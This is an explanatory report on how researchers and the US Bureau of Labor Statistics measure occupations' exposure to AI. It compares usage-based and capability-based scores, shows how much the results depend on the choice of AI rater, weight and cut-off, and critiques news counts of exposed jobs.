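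Dividing by overrepresentation also raises the scores of occupations simply because they employ many people. After the adjustment, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries as the most exposed occupations, yet AI is unlikely to be able to do more of a cashier's work than an actuary's. The 42% and 93% are therefore better as evidence that results depend on the platform than as measurements of the size of the bias.

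Thresholds reduce this bias but don't remove it. A common task may still fall short of 100 records if the people who do it rarely use Claude. Tomlinson and colleagues similarly describe their own data as "only one slice of the AI market". They note that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics, and that their threshold gives some protection against such differences.

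### Why the records are still useful

Usage records show what people do with AI, which raters cannot work out from task descriptions. For instance, authorizing drug refills counts as directly exposed in the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed up the task, but they found no sign of Claude doing it. Such gaps, which a capability-based score cannot reveal, could be due to legal limits or the need for particular software or human checking.

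The records are also frequent and detailed. Anthropic released five sets between December 2024 and February 2026, while the official estimates of employment by occupation pool three years of surveys. Most surveys of workers are too small to give reliable figures for individual occupations, let alone tasks. Despite their criticism, Yin and Ogut consider the records informative about what active users do with AI.

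There is modest evidence that data on recorded use add information to capability scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every additional ten percentage points of observed exposure, the BLS projected about 0.6 points less employment growth over the decade to 2034. The Eloundou capability scores alone showed no such relationship. But this finding compares exposure with a forecast rather than with actual changes in employment, and the forecasters had already considered AI for some occupations, including paralegals.

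Frequent records are less helpful for tracking change, because a product's users change as well as how they use it. Between Anthropic's first and last data releases, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. During those 14 months, Anthropic also released new models, launched a coding tool and gained business customers. Microsoft's scores rose during the nine months of its data, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users were probably the reason, since another analysis of the same period found that individual users' activities became less varied.

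A statistical agency that published such scores every quarter could therefore report more exposed jobs after an AI company cut its prices or signed a large customer, even if AI use across the workforce had not changed. Records from several companies would reduce the problem, since workers who switched products would stay in the data. But the records would still leave out people who don't use AI, and without knowing how many of them each occupation has, the agency could not calculate what share of the occupation's workers use it.

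## Why exposure measures disagree

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI in one study and barely exposed in another, even if both start from the same list of tasks. The researchers may define exposure differently, use different raters, give different weight to software that doesn't exist yet, or choose different cut-offs. Changing the definition can rearrange the whole ranking of occupations. Changing the rater, weight or cut-off usually leaves the ranking recognizable, but it can change the number of exposed workers by tens of millions.

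### Different ideas of exposure

Early measures of automation mostly dealt with computers and robots taking over routine work. According to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), those measures put lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs most at risk, while newer AI measures give the highest scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. A warehouse packer can therefore rank near the top of an early measure and near the bottom of a newer one, and both can be right because they cover different technologies.

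*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) shows how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in subject. The study scores work for automation in general and also for narrower features, such as how much of it is physical. It then compares both kinds of score with existing measures:

| Existing measure | Correlation with general score | Matching feature | Correlation with matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
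| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | 0.22 | Work suited to models like those behind chatbots | 0.78 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.10 | Work in which AI plays a material part | 0.61 |
| Webb's robot scores | 0.05 | Physical work | 0.72 |

The study fixed these matches in advance, so the higher correlations did not come from searching through many features for the best fit. The general score correlates better, at 0.45, with Frey and Osborne's estimate of which jobs computers could take over, because both cover automation broadly.

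Webb's AI scores, which come from patents, also differ from other measures. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) compares them with Felten's scores and with ratings by four AI models. Those five measures had correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 with one another, while Webb's scores had a correlation of at most about 0.10 with any of them.

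The difference also affects employment research. Ogut and Yin used each measure to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The five similar measures gave estimates between −0.26 and −0.20, while Webb's gave +0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports this as an elevenfold difference, which is that large only because Webb's estimate is so close to zero. Among the other five, the largest estimate is about a third bigger in magnitude than the smallest.

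### AI exposure or desk work?

Measures that agree with one another may still be measuring something other than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this for two leading scores across 773 occupations, by comparing them with simple indices of the cognitive and manual abilities each occupation requires. The comparison also included Webb's scores and a standard index of routine work. These were the correlations:

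| Score | Cognitive abilities | Manual abilities | Routine work | Webb's AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.85 | −0.91 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | 0.70 | −0.83 | −0.30 | −0.03 |

The cognitive index alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in Felten's scores and about half of the variation in the GPT-4 ratings. Rai concludes that both scores are largely relabeled measures of cognitive work. Pay data also support this conclusion. More exposed occupations pay more on average, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less. The higher pay seems to be associated with cognitive work in general rather than with anything the scores add about AI.

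Ogut and Yin's results support this. They built an index from 232 O\*NET attributes, such as reading comprehension and manual dexterity, without using any AI ratings. Its rank correlation with their combined score, which draws on the five similar measures, was 0.87. Across 333 occupations, the combined score's rank correlation with workers' reports of using AI was only 0.28. That correlation should be modest, because people don't adopt every tool that could help them, but the combined score still correlates much more strongly with the index than with reported AI use.

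Some of the overlap is expected. Language models process text and can't do physical work, so any valid measure of exposure to them should be higher for cognitive work. Felten's method also averages ratings of abilities, which builds in some correlation with an index of cognitive abilities. Webb's scores have a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content, but that doesn't make them a better measure of AI exposure. Rai notes that their validity is untested.

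The finding matters most for research on the effects of AI. If exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, anything else that affected desk jobs in the same years, such as the spread of remote work, can look like an effect of AI. The finding also matters for counting jobs, because the number of "exposed" workers may be close to the number of people who work at desks, which an agency could have estimated before ChatGPT was released.

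### One set of instructions, four AI raters

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much exposure scores depend on which model rates the tasks. They had newer models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, rate the same O\*NET tasks under the instructions GPT-4 had followed in 2023. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with the highest-scoring model as with the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

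Differences for single occupations could be larger. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%. Claude also scored managers highly, from chief executives to factory floor supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low scores. These differences seem to come from how the question is interpreted. Supervising looks much more exposed if it is taken to mean drawing up schedules and writing reports rather than dealing with people on the factory floor.

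The newer models might give higher ratings because AI has improved. GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's on average, and Yin attributes some of the rise to newer models having information about recent capabilities. But Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4, and its ratings were the lowest of the four, so model age can't fully explain the differences.

Published summaries disagree about what the headline range of 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", and the Financial Times also describes it as a share of jobs. The first reading is almost certainly correct, because the paper being summarized reports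 a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. The share of occupations at high risk has a wider range, from 3% under one model to 51% under another, according to Northwestern University. The two ranges are easy to confuse because both end at about 51%.

The choice of rater also affected the employment results. In data on individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In county data, the estimate was negative and significant with one rater but positive and insignificant with another, so the evidence of job losses disappeared when the rater changed. Yin writes in an opinion piece that exposure "predicted employment gains" under one model, which is too strong because an insignificant estimate is compatible with no relationship.

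### Do the raters at least agree on the ranking?

Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". Yet Ogut and Yin's paper uses the same four models, and their scores have correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. Both statements could be true if they concern different scores. The opinion piece mentions direct exposure. In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 also agreed much less on direct exposure than on exposure of any kind. Mouchel and colleagues found something similar for whole occupations. The rank correlation between their index and the 2023 scores was 0.92 when software-dependent tasks had a weight of one half, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counted.

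The low agreement rate may also be a poor measure of how similarly the raters rank tasks. If one rater considers 51% of tasks exposed and another only 14%, they must disagree on at least 37% of tasks, so they can't agree on more than 63%. An agreement rate of 57% would be close to that maximum, and the two raters could still put tasks in nearly the same order.

AI raters don't always differ this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models from different companies use a new set of instructions to rate about 18,000 tasks on whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 or 33.1 out of 100, depending on the model. The correlation across occupations was 0.97 for the two closest models. The instructions include a separate check for physical work, which may leave less room for interpretation.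 The models are also about the same age, which could make them more alike than raters from different years.

### Adding rater disagreement to the margin of error

A survey's usual margin of error covers only the chance in drawing a sample. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, developed a way to also include disagreement between raters. They had nine AI models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each activity was to their job.

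They first measured how consistently the ratings rank the 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation when one feature of the process changes. A value of 1 means the order stays the same.

| What changes | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs of the same model | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |
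| Company | 0.76 |

Some studies run the same model several times to show that their ratings are reliable, but this measures only the smallest source of disagreement. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model did. Averaging across all nine raters raised consistency from 0.75 to 0.96.

To carry the disagreement into an estimate of, say, how pay changed in exposed occupations, Henseke and colleagues repeat the analysis once for each rater. They report the full range of results and also combine them with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

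total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance between raters

Here m is the number of raters. Suppose three raters' scores lead to estimates of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is −0.2. An analyst who ignores the disagreement would report a 95% margin of about ±0.2, which just rules out zero. The sampling variance and the variance between raters are both 0.01, so the formula gives a total variance of about 0.023 and a margin of about ±0.3, which no longer rules out zero.

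Henseke and colleagues found that disagreement mattered little in one application and a great deal in another. After 2022, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations in Britain narrowed by about 2% under the pooled estimate, and all nine raters gave the same direction. Disagreement between raters made up about a twentieth of the variance. (The narrowing began before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that AI was the cause.)

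In data on online job advertisements, disagreement among the nine raters made up 92% of the variance. At first all nine gave a negative result. Once the analysis allowed occupations suited to remote work to follow their own trend, seven raters gave a significant positive result, two gave a small negative one, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had used only one of the seven would have reported a significant increase in advertisements for exposed occupations. Sampling error was so small that nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the raters, and collecting more advertisements would not reduce it.

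The method has limits that Henseke and colleagues acknowledge. The nine models are not a random sample of possible raters, so the combined margin has no exact statistical meaning. They also divide each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + error of this rater + random error

Using several raters reveals the last two parts, but no number of raters can separate the shared error from true exposure. AI models train on much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will change, so they could all share the same mistaken belief. Ogut and Yin checked their four AI raters for common errors by removing what the ratings shared and looking for correlations in what was left. These were below 0.1, but the check can't detect an error that all four share, because removing the common part removes that error too.

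### From 5.5 million exposed workers to 74.1 million

Even with one set of ratings, the count depends on the weight given to tasks that need further software or image capabilities. Mouchel and colleagues varied this weight and counted American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, separately for GPT-4's 2023 ratings (their benchmark) and two versions of their own index. Both versions combine ratings by seven smaller AI models, which also received news articles, research abstracts and information about working conditions. One version is a plain average, while the other weights the models to fit recorded Claude use.

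| Weight | 2023 benchmark (millions) | New index, plain average (millions) | New index, fitted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the benchmark, about 4% of workers are exposed when the weight is 0, 28% when it is 0.5 and 57% when it is 1. The new index is less sensitive to the weight, but its count of exposed workers still rises by a factor of 3.5 for the plain average and about 5 for the fitted version.

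The benchmark is so sensitive to the weight because 41% of its tasks are in the classes that need further software or image capabilities. The new raters put between 12% and 24% of tasks in those classes, and six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. If GPT-4 rated 20% of an occupation's tasks as directly exposed and 70% as dependent on software, the occupation's score would be 0.2 + 0.7 × weight, which passes 0.5 once the weight exceeds 0.43. If a new rater gave 35% and 20%, the score would be 0.35 + 0.2 × weight, which passes 0.5 only when the weight exceeds 0.75. The new score is higher at low weights and lower at high ones. For the same reason, both versions of the new index count more exposed workers than the benchmark does at a weight of 0, and fewer than it does at a weight of 1.

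The material accompanying the instructions also affects the count. Without the articles, the working conditions and a requirement to break each task into steps, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, using a plain average and a weight of one half. Adding them reduced the count to 39.0 million. In the fitted version, the extra material moved 136 occupations below the cut-off and none above it. The experiment changed all this material at once, so it doesn't show which part made the difference.

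Some individual occupations changed a lot between the benchmark and the fitted version:

| Occupation | 2023 benchmark | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The increases for paralegals and market research analysts are plausible, since much of their work is finding and summarizing documents, and the newer instructions assume a more capable AI system. The fall for court reporters is more debatable, because software can already transcribe speech. Mouchel and colleagues say scores fell most for jobs built around physical work or real-time interaction, and the AI system in their instructions has no physical sensors. A rater who imagined a system with a microphone in the courtroom might well have given court reporters a higher score.

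These revisions also change who a program for exposed workers would help. With a weight of one half, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under the benchmark, compared with 0.5% under the fitted version. For the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues warn that fitting the index to Claude use favors the occupations of Claude's users, and recommend the plain average for describing what AI can do.

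### Small differences near a cut-off

A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in the count. For example, one rater might score five occupations, each with 100 workers, at 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, 200 workers count as exposed. If a second rater scores every occupation 0.05 higher, the ranking stays the same and the average rises only from 0.52 to 0.57, but the number of exposed workers doubles to 400.

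The British study is an extreme example. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across the nine raters, a factor of about 1.6, but the share of jobs above the 0.5 cut-off ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%.

Researchers also choose a cut-off earlier, when they decide how much time AI must save before a task counts as exposed. Eloundou and colleagues set it at half of the task's time, while Henseke and colleagues mostly used a quarter. When they raised it to half for one rater, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The two versions still ranked workers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

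Paralegals, for example, score 0.53 in the 2023 benchmark, just above the cut-off, so a slightly stricter rater or a slightly lower weight could remove all 376,200 of their jobs from the count. They score 0.86 under the new index and would stay in the count even if that score fell by a third.

### Which uses survive the disagreement

Most recent measures of exposure to generative AI rank occupations fairly similarly. Rank correlations between the nine raters in the British study ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and the correlation between the 2023 benchmark and the fitted version of Mouchel and colleagues' index was 0.91. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reached similar findings about AI and employment with each of five exposure measures. This agreement makes a result less likely to depend on one unusual measure. But if the measures all rank desk work above manual work, getting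 the same result with five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

Agreement among measures also doesn't show that AI caused a result. Ogut and Yin combined their five similar measures into a single, statistically significant employment estimate of −0.24. When they left out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic changed who was working, the estimate became +0.04 and was no longer significant. Leaving out those years affected the result more than switching among the five measures did.

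Two measures with similar rankings can also lead to different conclusions once researchers adjust for other features of occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) examined whether AI exposure is higher in jobs with unpleasant conditions, such as hazards and repetitive work. Exposure was lower in such jobs under both Felten's scores and the GPT-4 ratings. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, preparation and pay, the relationship remained for Felten's scores, but for the GPT-4 ratings it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Such adjustments remove much of what the two measures have in common, so their differences matter more.

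Comparisons between broad groups are fairly reliable. In the British study, workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations ranked on average 37 percentile points above those in the two less skilled groups, and no rater put the gap below 31 points. Every rater placed the three lowest-ranked occupations among the lowest eight of 78. Positions at the top of the list were less stable, with media professionals ranking anywhere from 1st to 15th, partly because the survey included only 34 of them. A ranking can therefore support the claim that office work is more exposed than construction, but it is much weaker evidence that one professional occupation is more exposed than another.

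Some evidence also links the rankings to real behavior. Given one British worker who reports using AI and one who doesn't, the benchmark rater's index ranks the user higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the economic policy think tank Equitable Growth, calls exposure scores "conjecture" and says nobody can yet know whether they are correct. That criticism is fair for predictions about jobs, but a little too harsh on the scores' ability to show where people are more likely to use AI.

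Even so, the think tank suggests the scores could help governments decide where to direct support. This is reasonable if officials use the scores to choose which broad groups of workers to study or consult first. Using a cut-off score to decide who is eligible for support is much riskier, because a different rater or weight could exclude whole occupations.

National totals are the least reliable figures. The range from 5.5 million to 74.1 million comes from changing the weight alone, with the same rater, instructions and cut-off. A total can still be useful for answering a narrow question, such as how many workers are in occupations where a particular rater judged that a chatbot alone could halve the time for most tasks. But *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that other people who use the figures don't always repeat the limits that Eloundou and colleagues set out for their scores.

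Changes in a total over time are especially hard to interpret. If an agency replaced its AI rater with a newer model, the number of exposed jobs could rise or fall by millions even if neither AI nor anyone's work had changed. The agency could have both raters score the same tasks for one year to separate the effect of the switch from real change, but it would still have to decide which result to publish as the official total.

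## The official US categories of AI exposure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has so far avoided having to choose an official total of jobs affected by AI. On August 27, 2026, its *Employment Projections* (2026) sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure, alongside job projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories show how occupations compare with one another, not how many jobs AI affects. The projections include the agency's own judgments about how AI will change employment, but the categories come entirely from other researchers' exposure scores.

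### From five scores to one category

BLS combined three capability-based measures, which it calls "theoretical", and two usage-based measures, which it calls "observed". The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists who or what made the judgments behind each one, and the date of the information:

| Source | Type | Who or what judged | Date of AI information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Capability-based | Survey respondents | 2020 |
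| Eloundou and colleagues | Capability-based | Language model experts and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Capability-based | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory (Anthropic) | Usage-based | Claude | 2025, with task ratings from 2023 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | Usage-based | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | Mostly 2024 |

The five sources use different scales, so BLS first replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations in that source with a strictly lower score. If a source covers 800 occupations and one of them outscores 600 others, that occupation's rank is 0.75.

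Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their scores, one for each combination of two sets of raters and three weights for tasks that need further software. BLS ranked occupations under all six and took each occupation's median rank. This largely avoids the dispute over which weight to use, because the choice usually affects a ranking much less than a count.

Some sources don't cover every occupation, so 211 of the 4,155 ranks (five for each of 831 occupations) were missing. BLS predicted each missing rank from the occupation's other ranks and its major group in the official occupational list. Only 5% of all ranks are predictions, but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, which were missing almost three of their five ranks on average. The categories of those occupations therefore depend heavily on how similar occupations scored.

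BLS then took two medians for each occupation, one across the three capability-based ranks and one across the two usage-based ranks. The imaginary claims assistants, with invented ranks, show how this works:

| Source | Percentile rank | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.60 | |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.72 | |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic | 0.50 | |
| Microsoft | 0.80 | 0.65 |

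The median of three ranks is the middle one, but the median of two is their average, which can hide a large disagreement. An occupation that ranked 0.2 in Anthropic's measure and 0.9 in Microsoft's would get 0.55, which looks like moderate use although neither source found that.

Finally, BLS used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The claims assistants, with medians of 0.70 and 0.65, would join the group with the closest values. The boundaries between groups depend on the other occupations' medians, so unlike the cut-offs in earlier studies, they don't represent a fixed amount such as "half of all tasks".

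### Why 206 occupations are "very high"

BLS put 206 of the 831 occupations (24.8%) in the very high category, according to the technology news site TechInformed. A share near a quarter is unsurprising, because percentile ranks spread occupations fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so dividing them into four groups tends to produce groups of similar size.

The ranks also discard the information an agency would need for a count. Suppose there were only four occupations, and AI then became able to help with twice as many tasks in each:

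| Occupation | Tasks exposed before | Rank before | Tasks exposed after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 5% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Nurses | 15% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.25 |
| Claims assistants | 30% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Paralegals | 40% | 0.75 | 80% | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the number of exposed occupations would rise from zero to two. The ranks don't change, and paralegals stay at the top. They would also be at the top if AI stopped improving, or if all four original percentages had been a tenth as large. An occupation can even fall in rank while AI becomes able to do more of its work, if AI improves faster at the work of other occupations.

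Adding up the jobs in the 206 occupations would produce a total that is hard to interpret. The ranking counts each occupation once, whether it has 12,000 jobs (credit authorizers, checkers and clerks) or 2.8 million (customer service representatives). A few large occupations crossing a category boundary could add millions of jobs to the total even if their scores had barely changed. Splitting one occupation into several in the official list would also change the ranks of others.

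News coverage didn't always keep these distinctions. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) described the 206 as jobs under the "very high" *impact* of AI, although BLS had not measured impact or individual jobs. Wallace was more careful, explaining in the CNN article *What to expect from Friday's jobs report* that the categories were meant to help with career decisions and not to forecast employment.

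### How independent are the five sources?

Three of the five sources BLS combines depend on the same work, so the five aren't independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the Eloundou test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes to the same O\*NET tasks. Anthropic's measure excludes tasks that the 2023 Eloundou ratings classed as unexposed. BLS discloses both connections, but its method doesn't correct for them.

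The overlap matters most in the capability-based median. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so when the two related measures agree closely, the third has almost no influence. For claims assistants, Eloundou's and Eisfeldt's ranks are 0.72 and 0.70, so the median must be between those two numbers whatever Felten's rank is.

A mistake in the 2023 ratings can therefore lower both of an occupation's medians. If the raters wrongly decided that AI couldn't help claims assistants inspect cars, Eloundou's rank would be too low, and Eisfeldt's probably would be too, because GPT-3.5 was given the same question about the same task. Anthropic's measure would then exclude any recorded use of Claude for inspections. Microsoft's measure doesn't use the Eloundou ratings, so it could partly correct the error, but only in the usage-based median.

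The sources share other weaknesses. All five rely on O\*NET's descriptions of occupations, and four rely at least partly on the judgments of AI models, which can differ sharply between models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists dependence on particular models and instructions among the limits of its categories, but it gives no margin of error to show how many occupations would change category with different models or instructions.

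### AI from 2023 in a product from 2026

All the capability-based sources describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, at least three years before BLS published the categories. AI models have since become able to complete longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests them, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

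Ratings from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. That would invalidate an absolute count of exposed jobs, but it affects a ranking only if AI has improved more at some kinds of work than at others.

The ranking of occupations has probably held up. METR's tasks are largely about software, so its results don't show equal progress in the work of nurses or roofers. Programmers already ranked near the top on most measures, and further progress in coding can't move them much higher. Errors are more likely for work that the older sources left out. BLS warns that most of its sources cover language and exclude image and video generation, so animators and graphic designers could rank lower than they should.

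The usage-based sources are newer but don't fully solve the problem, because the 2023 ratings still determine which Claude records count. BLS also cautions that both sources may reflect early adopters of particular products more than the wider workforce.

### What the categories are for

BLS offers the categories to people planning careers. It warns them that "low" exposure doesn't mean an occupation is safe, and that "high" exposure doesn't mean employment will fall. The categories also don't separate work AI might take over from work it might help with.

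The categories are most useful when read alongside the employment projections. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category, but TechInformed notes that BLS expects customer service employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, and web developer employment to grow by nearly 4%. The News International reported that more than 100 of the 206 very high occupations have median pay of at least $75,000 a year and should keep growing to 2035. A student who treated "very high" as a warning would avoid some well-paid occupations with good prospects.

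State agencies are also considering other uses, such as monitoring the labor market. In the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the department's director, Nancy Farias, said it was working to combine exposure measures like these with state employment data for that purpose. In July 2026 the department had already launched a tracker of unemployment claims by workers in occupations with different levels of exposure. This is a reasonable way to look for early signs of trouble. But the department also wrote of understanding "AI-related job loss trends", and a rise in claims from highly exposed occupations would not show that AI had caused it.

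### How BLS puts AI into its projections

BLS uses a different method to project employment. Its staff estimate how many people each industry will employ in ten years and what share of them will work in each occupation. For wage and salary jobs, the calculation is:

jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry's employment × occupation's share of it)

BLS mostly projects each occupation's share of an industry's jobs from past trends. When staff expect a new technology to change those trends, they adjust the share. Suppose an insurance industry has 100,000 jobs, and 5,000 of them, or 5%, are claims assistants. BLS expects the industry to grow to 110,000 jobs. At the same share, there would be 5,500 claims assistants. If staff think AI will reduce the share to 4%, they project 4,400, which is fewer than today even though the industry is growing.

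According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, the projections staff first used Felten's exposure scores, and later Eloundou's, to narrow down which occupations to examine. They then read research and industry reports, interviewed experts and wrote case studies. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says the research covered image and video generation and AI agents as well as language models. It therefore considered kinds of AI that most sources of the exposure categories leave out.

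BLS staff looked for AI effects in the occupations with high exposure scores, so it is partly circular to treat low projected growth in those occupations as evidence that the scores work.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) uses the examples of digital cameras and self-driving trucks to explain how BLS staff decide whether the evidence justifies adjusting a projection. In the early 2000s digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, even though past data showed no decline. In the 2010s BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

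BLS was right to wait on trucks and right that employment of photographic workers would decline, but it badly underestimated how fast. Their employment fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, nearly three times the projected rate. Two examples chosen by BLS's own economists can't establish how accurate its projections usually are, but they suggest that the agency's caution protects it better against exaggerated predictions than against sudden change.

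The case studies for the 2023–33 projections applied the same reasoning to AI:

| Occupation | Expected effect of AI | Projected change, 2023–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Faster coding, outweighed by demand for more software | +17.9% |
| Lawyers | Faster research, but people must still review the output | +5.2% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Much faster document review and research | +1.2% |
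| Credit analysts | Faster credit scores and reports | −3.9% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | Automatic damage estimates from photographs | −4.4% |
| Auto damage insurance appraisers | The same damage-assessment software | −9.2% |

These judgments can change quickly. Machovec and colleagues expected AI to increase demand for database administrators because companies would need better-organized data, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected growth of 8.2%. In explaining its 2024–34 projections, BLS instead expected the occupation's share of employment to fall as software automated some of its tasks and other workers took over the rest.

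The same list shows why even these adjustments don't isolate the effect of AI. In the invented example, the difference between 5,500 and 4,400 claims assistants would be the effect of AI if nothing else had changed the share. But for real claims adjusters, BLS attributes the falling share to "computer software and artificial intelligence" together. It attributes the decline in data entry work to several causes, which also include mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. BLS expects data entry employment to fall by 26% by 2035, but its figures don't show how much of that fall AI would cause.

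BLS also raises some projections because it expects the spread of AI to increase demand for electricity, data centers and the people who build AI systems. It projects that employment will grow by 25.1%, or 120,400 jobs, in the industry that includes data processing and computing infrastructure, and by 34.6% among data scientists. It expects office and administrative support occupations to lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI.

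None of this estimates total job losses from AI. BLS assumes full employment in 2035, so its projected total of 176.2 million jobs for that year depends mainly on the size of the labor force. In this method, AI can move jobs from one occupation to another but cannot cause mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, BLS would project more output and the same employment. If AI helped some industries more than others, the projections could change, but BLS has no data for estimating those differences and considers guessing them too speculative.

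The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and concedes that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress were much faster. METR's findings make that assumption look risky but don't refute it, because the projections depend on how fast employers adopt AI and reorganize work, which could take years even if the technology improves every few months.

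### How 18 examples became a count

News reports used some of this projections work to count exposed jobs well before the exposure categories came out. On May 15, 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* reported that employment in 18 occupations "flagged" by BLS as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. The 18 occupations had about 10 million jobs in total. The Daily Herald ran the same story as *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, and Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* repeated the figures.

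The list came from a November 2024 BLS article about the agency's projections. Bloomberg seems to have calculated the total from the agency's annual estimates of employment by occupation. BLS called the occupations "examples" that readers should not consider "exhaustive or definitive", and the Bloomberg story quoted this caveat near the end.

Two occupations largely determined how total employment changed. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, while medical secretaries gained roughly 125,000, judging from Bloomberg's finding that employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%. The remaining 16 together changed little. Bloomberg had a fair reason to leave out medical secretaries, since the health care boom was increasing their numbers. But leaving out customer service representatives instead would have turned the 1.6% fall into a rise of about 1.5%.

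The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could list an occupation as affected by AI even if it expected the occupation to grow. The growth in medical secretaries was therefore not necessarily a sign that BLS had been wrong about them, although Gizmodo took it as one. In a January 2026 article, BLS again listed medical secretaries as affected by AI but projected 4.2% growth in their employment, because demand for health care would outweigh the time AI saved on billing and claims.

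The survey is also poorly suited to measuring change over a single year. Each estimate pools three years of responses, so the estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 share about two-thirds of their data, and part of the reported change may have happened before May 2024.

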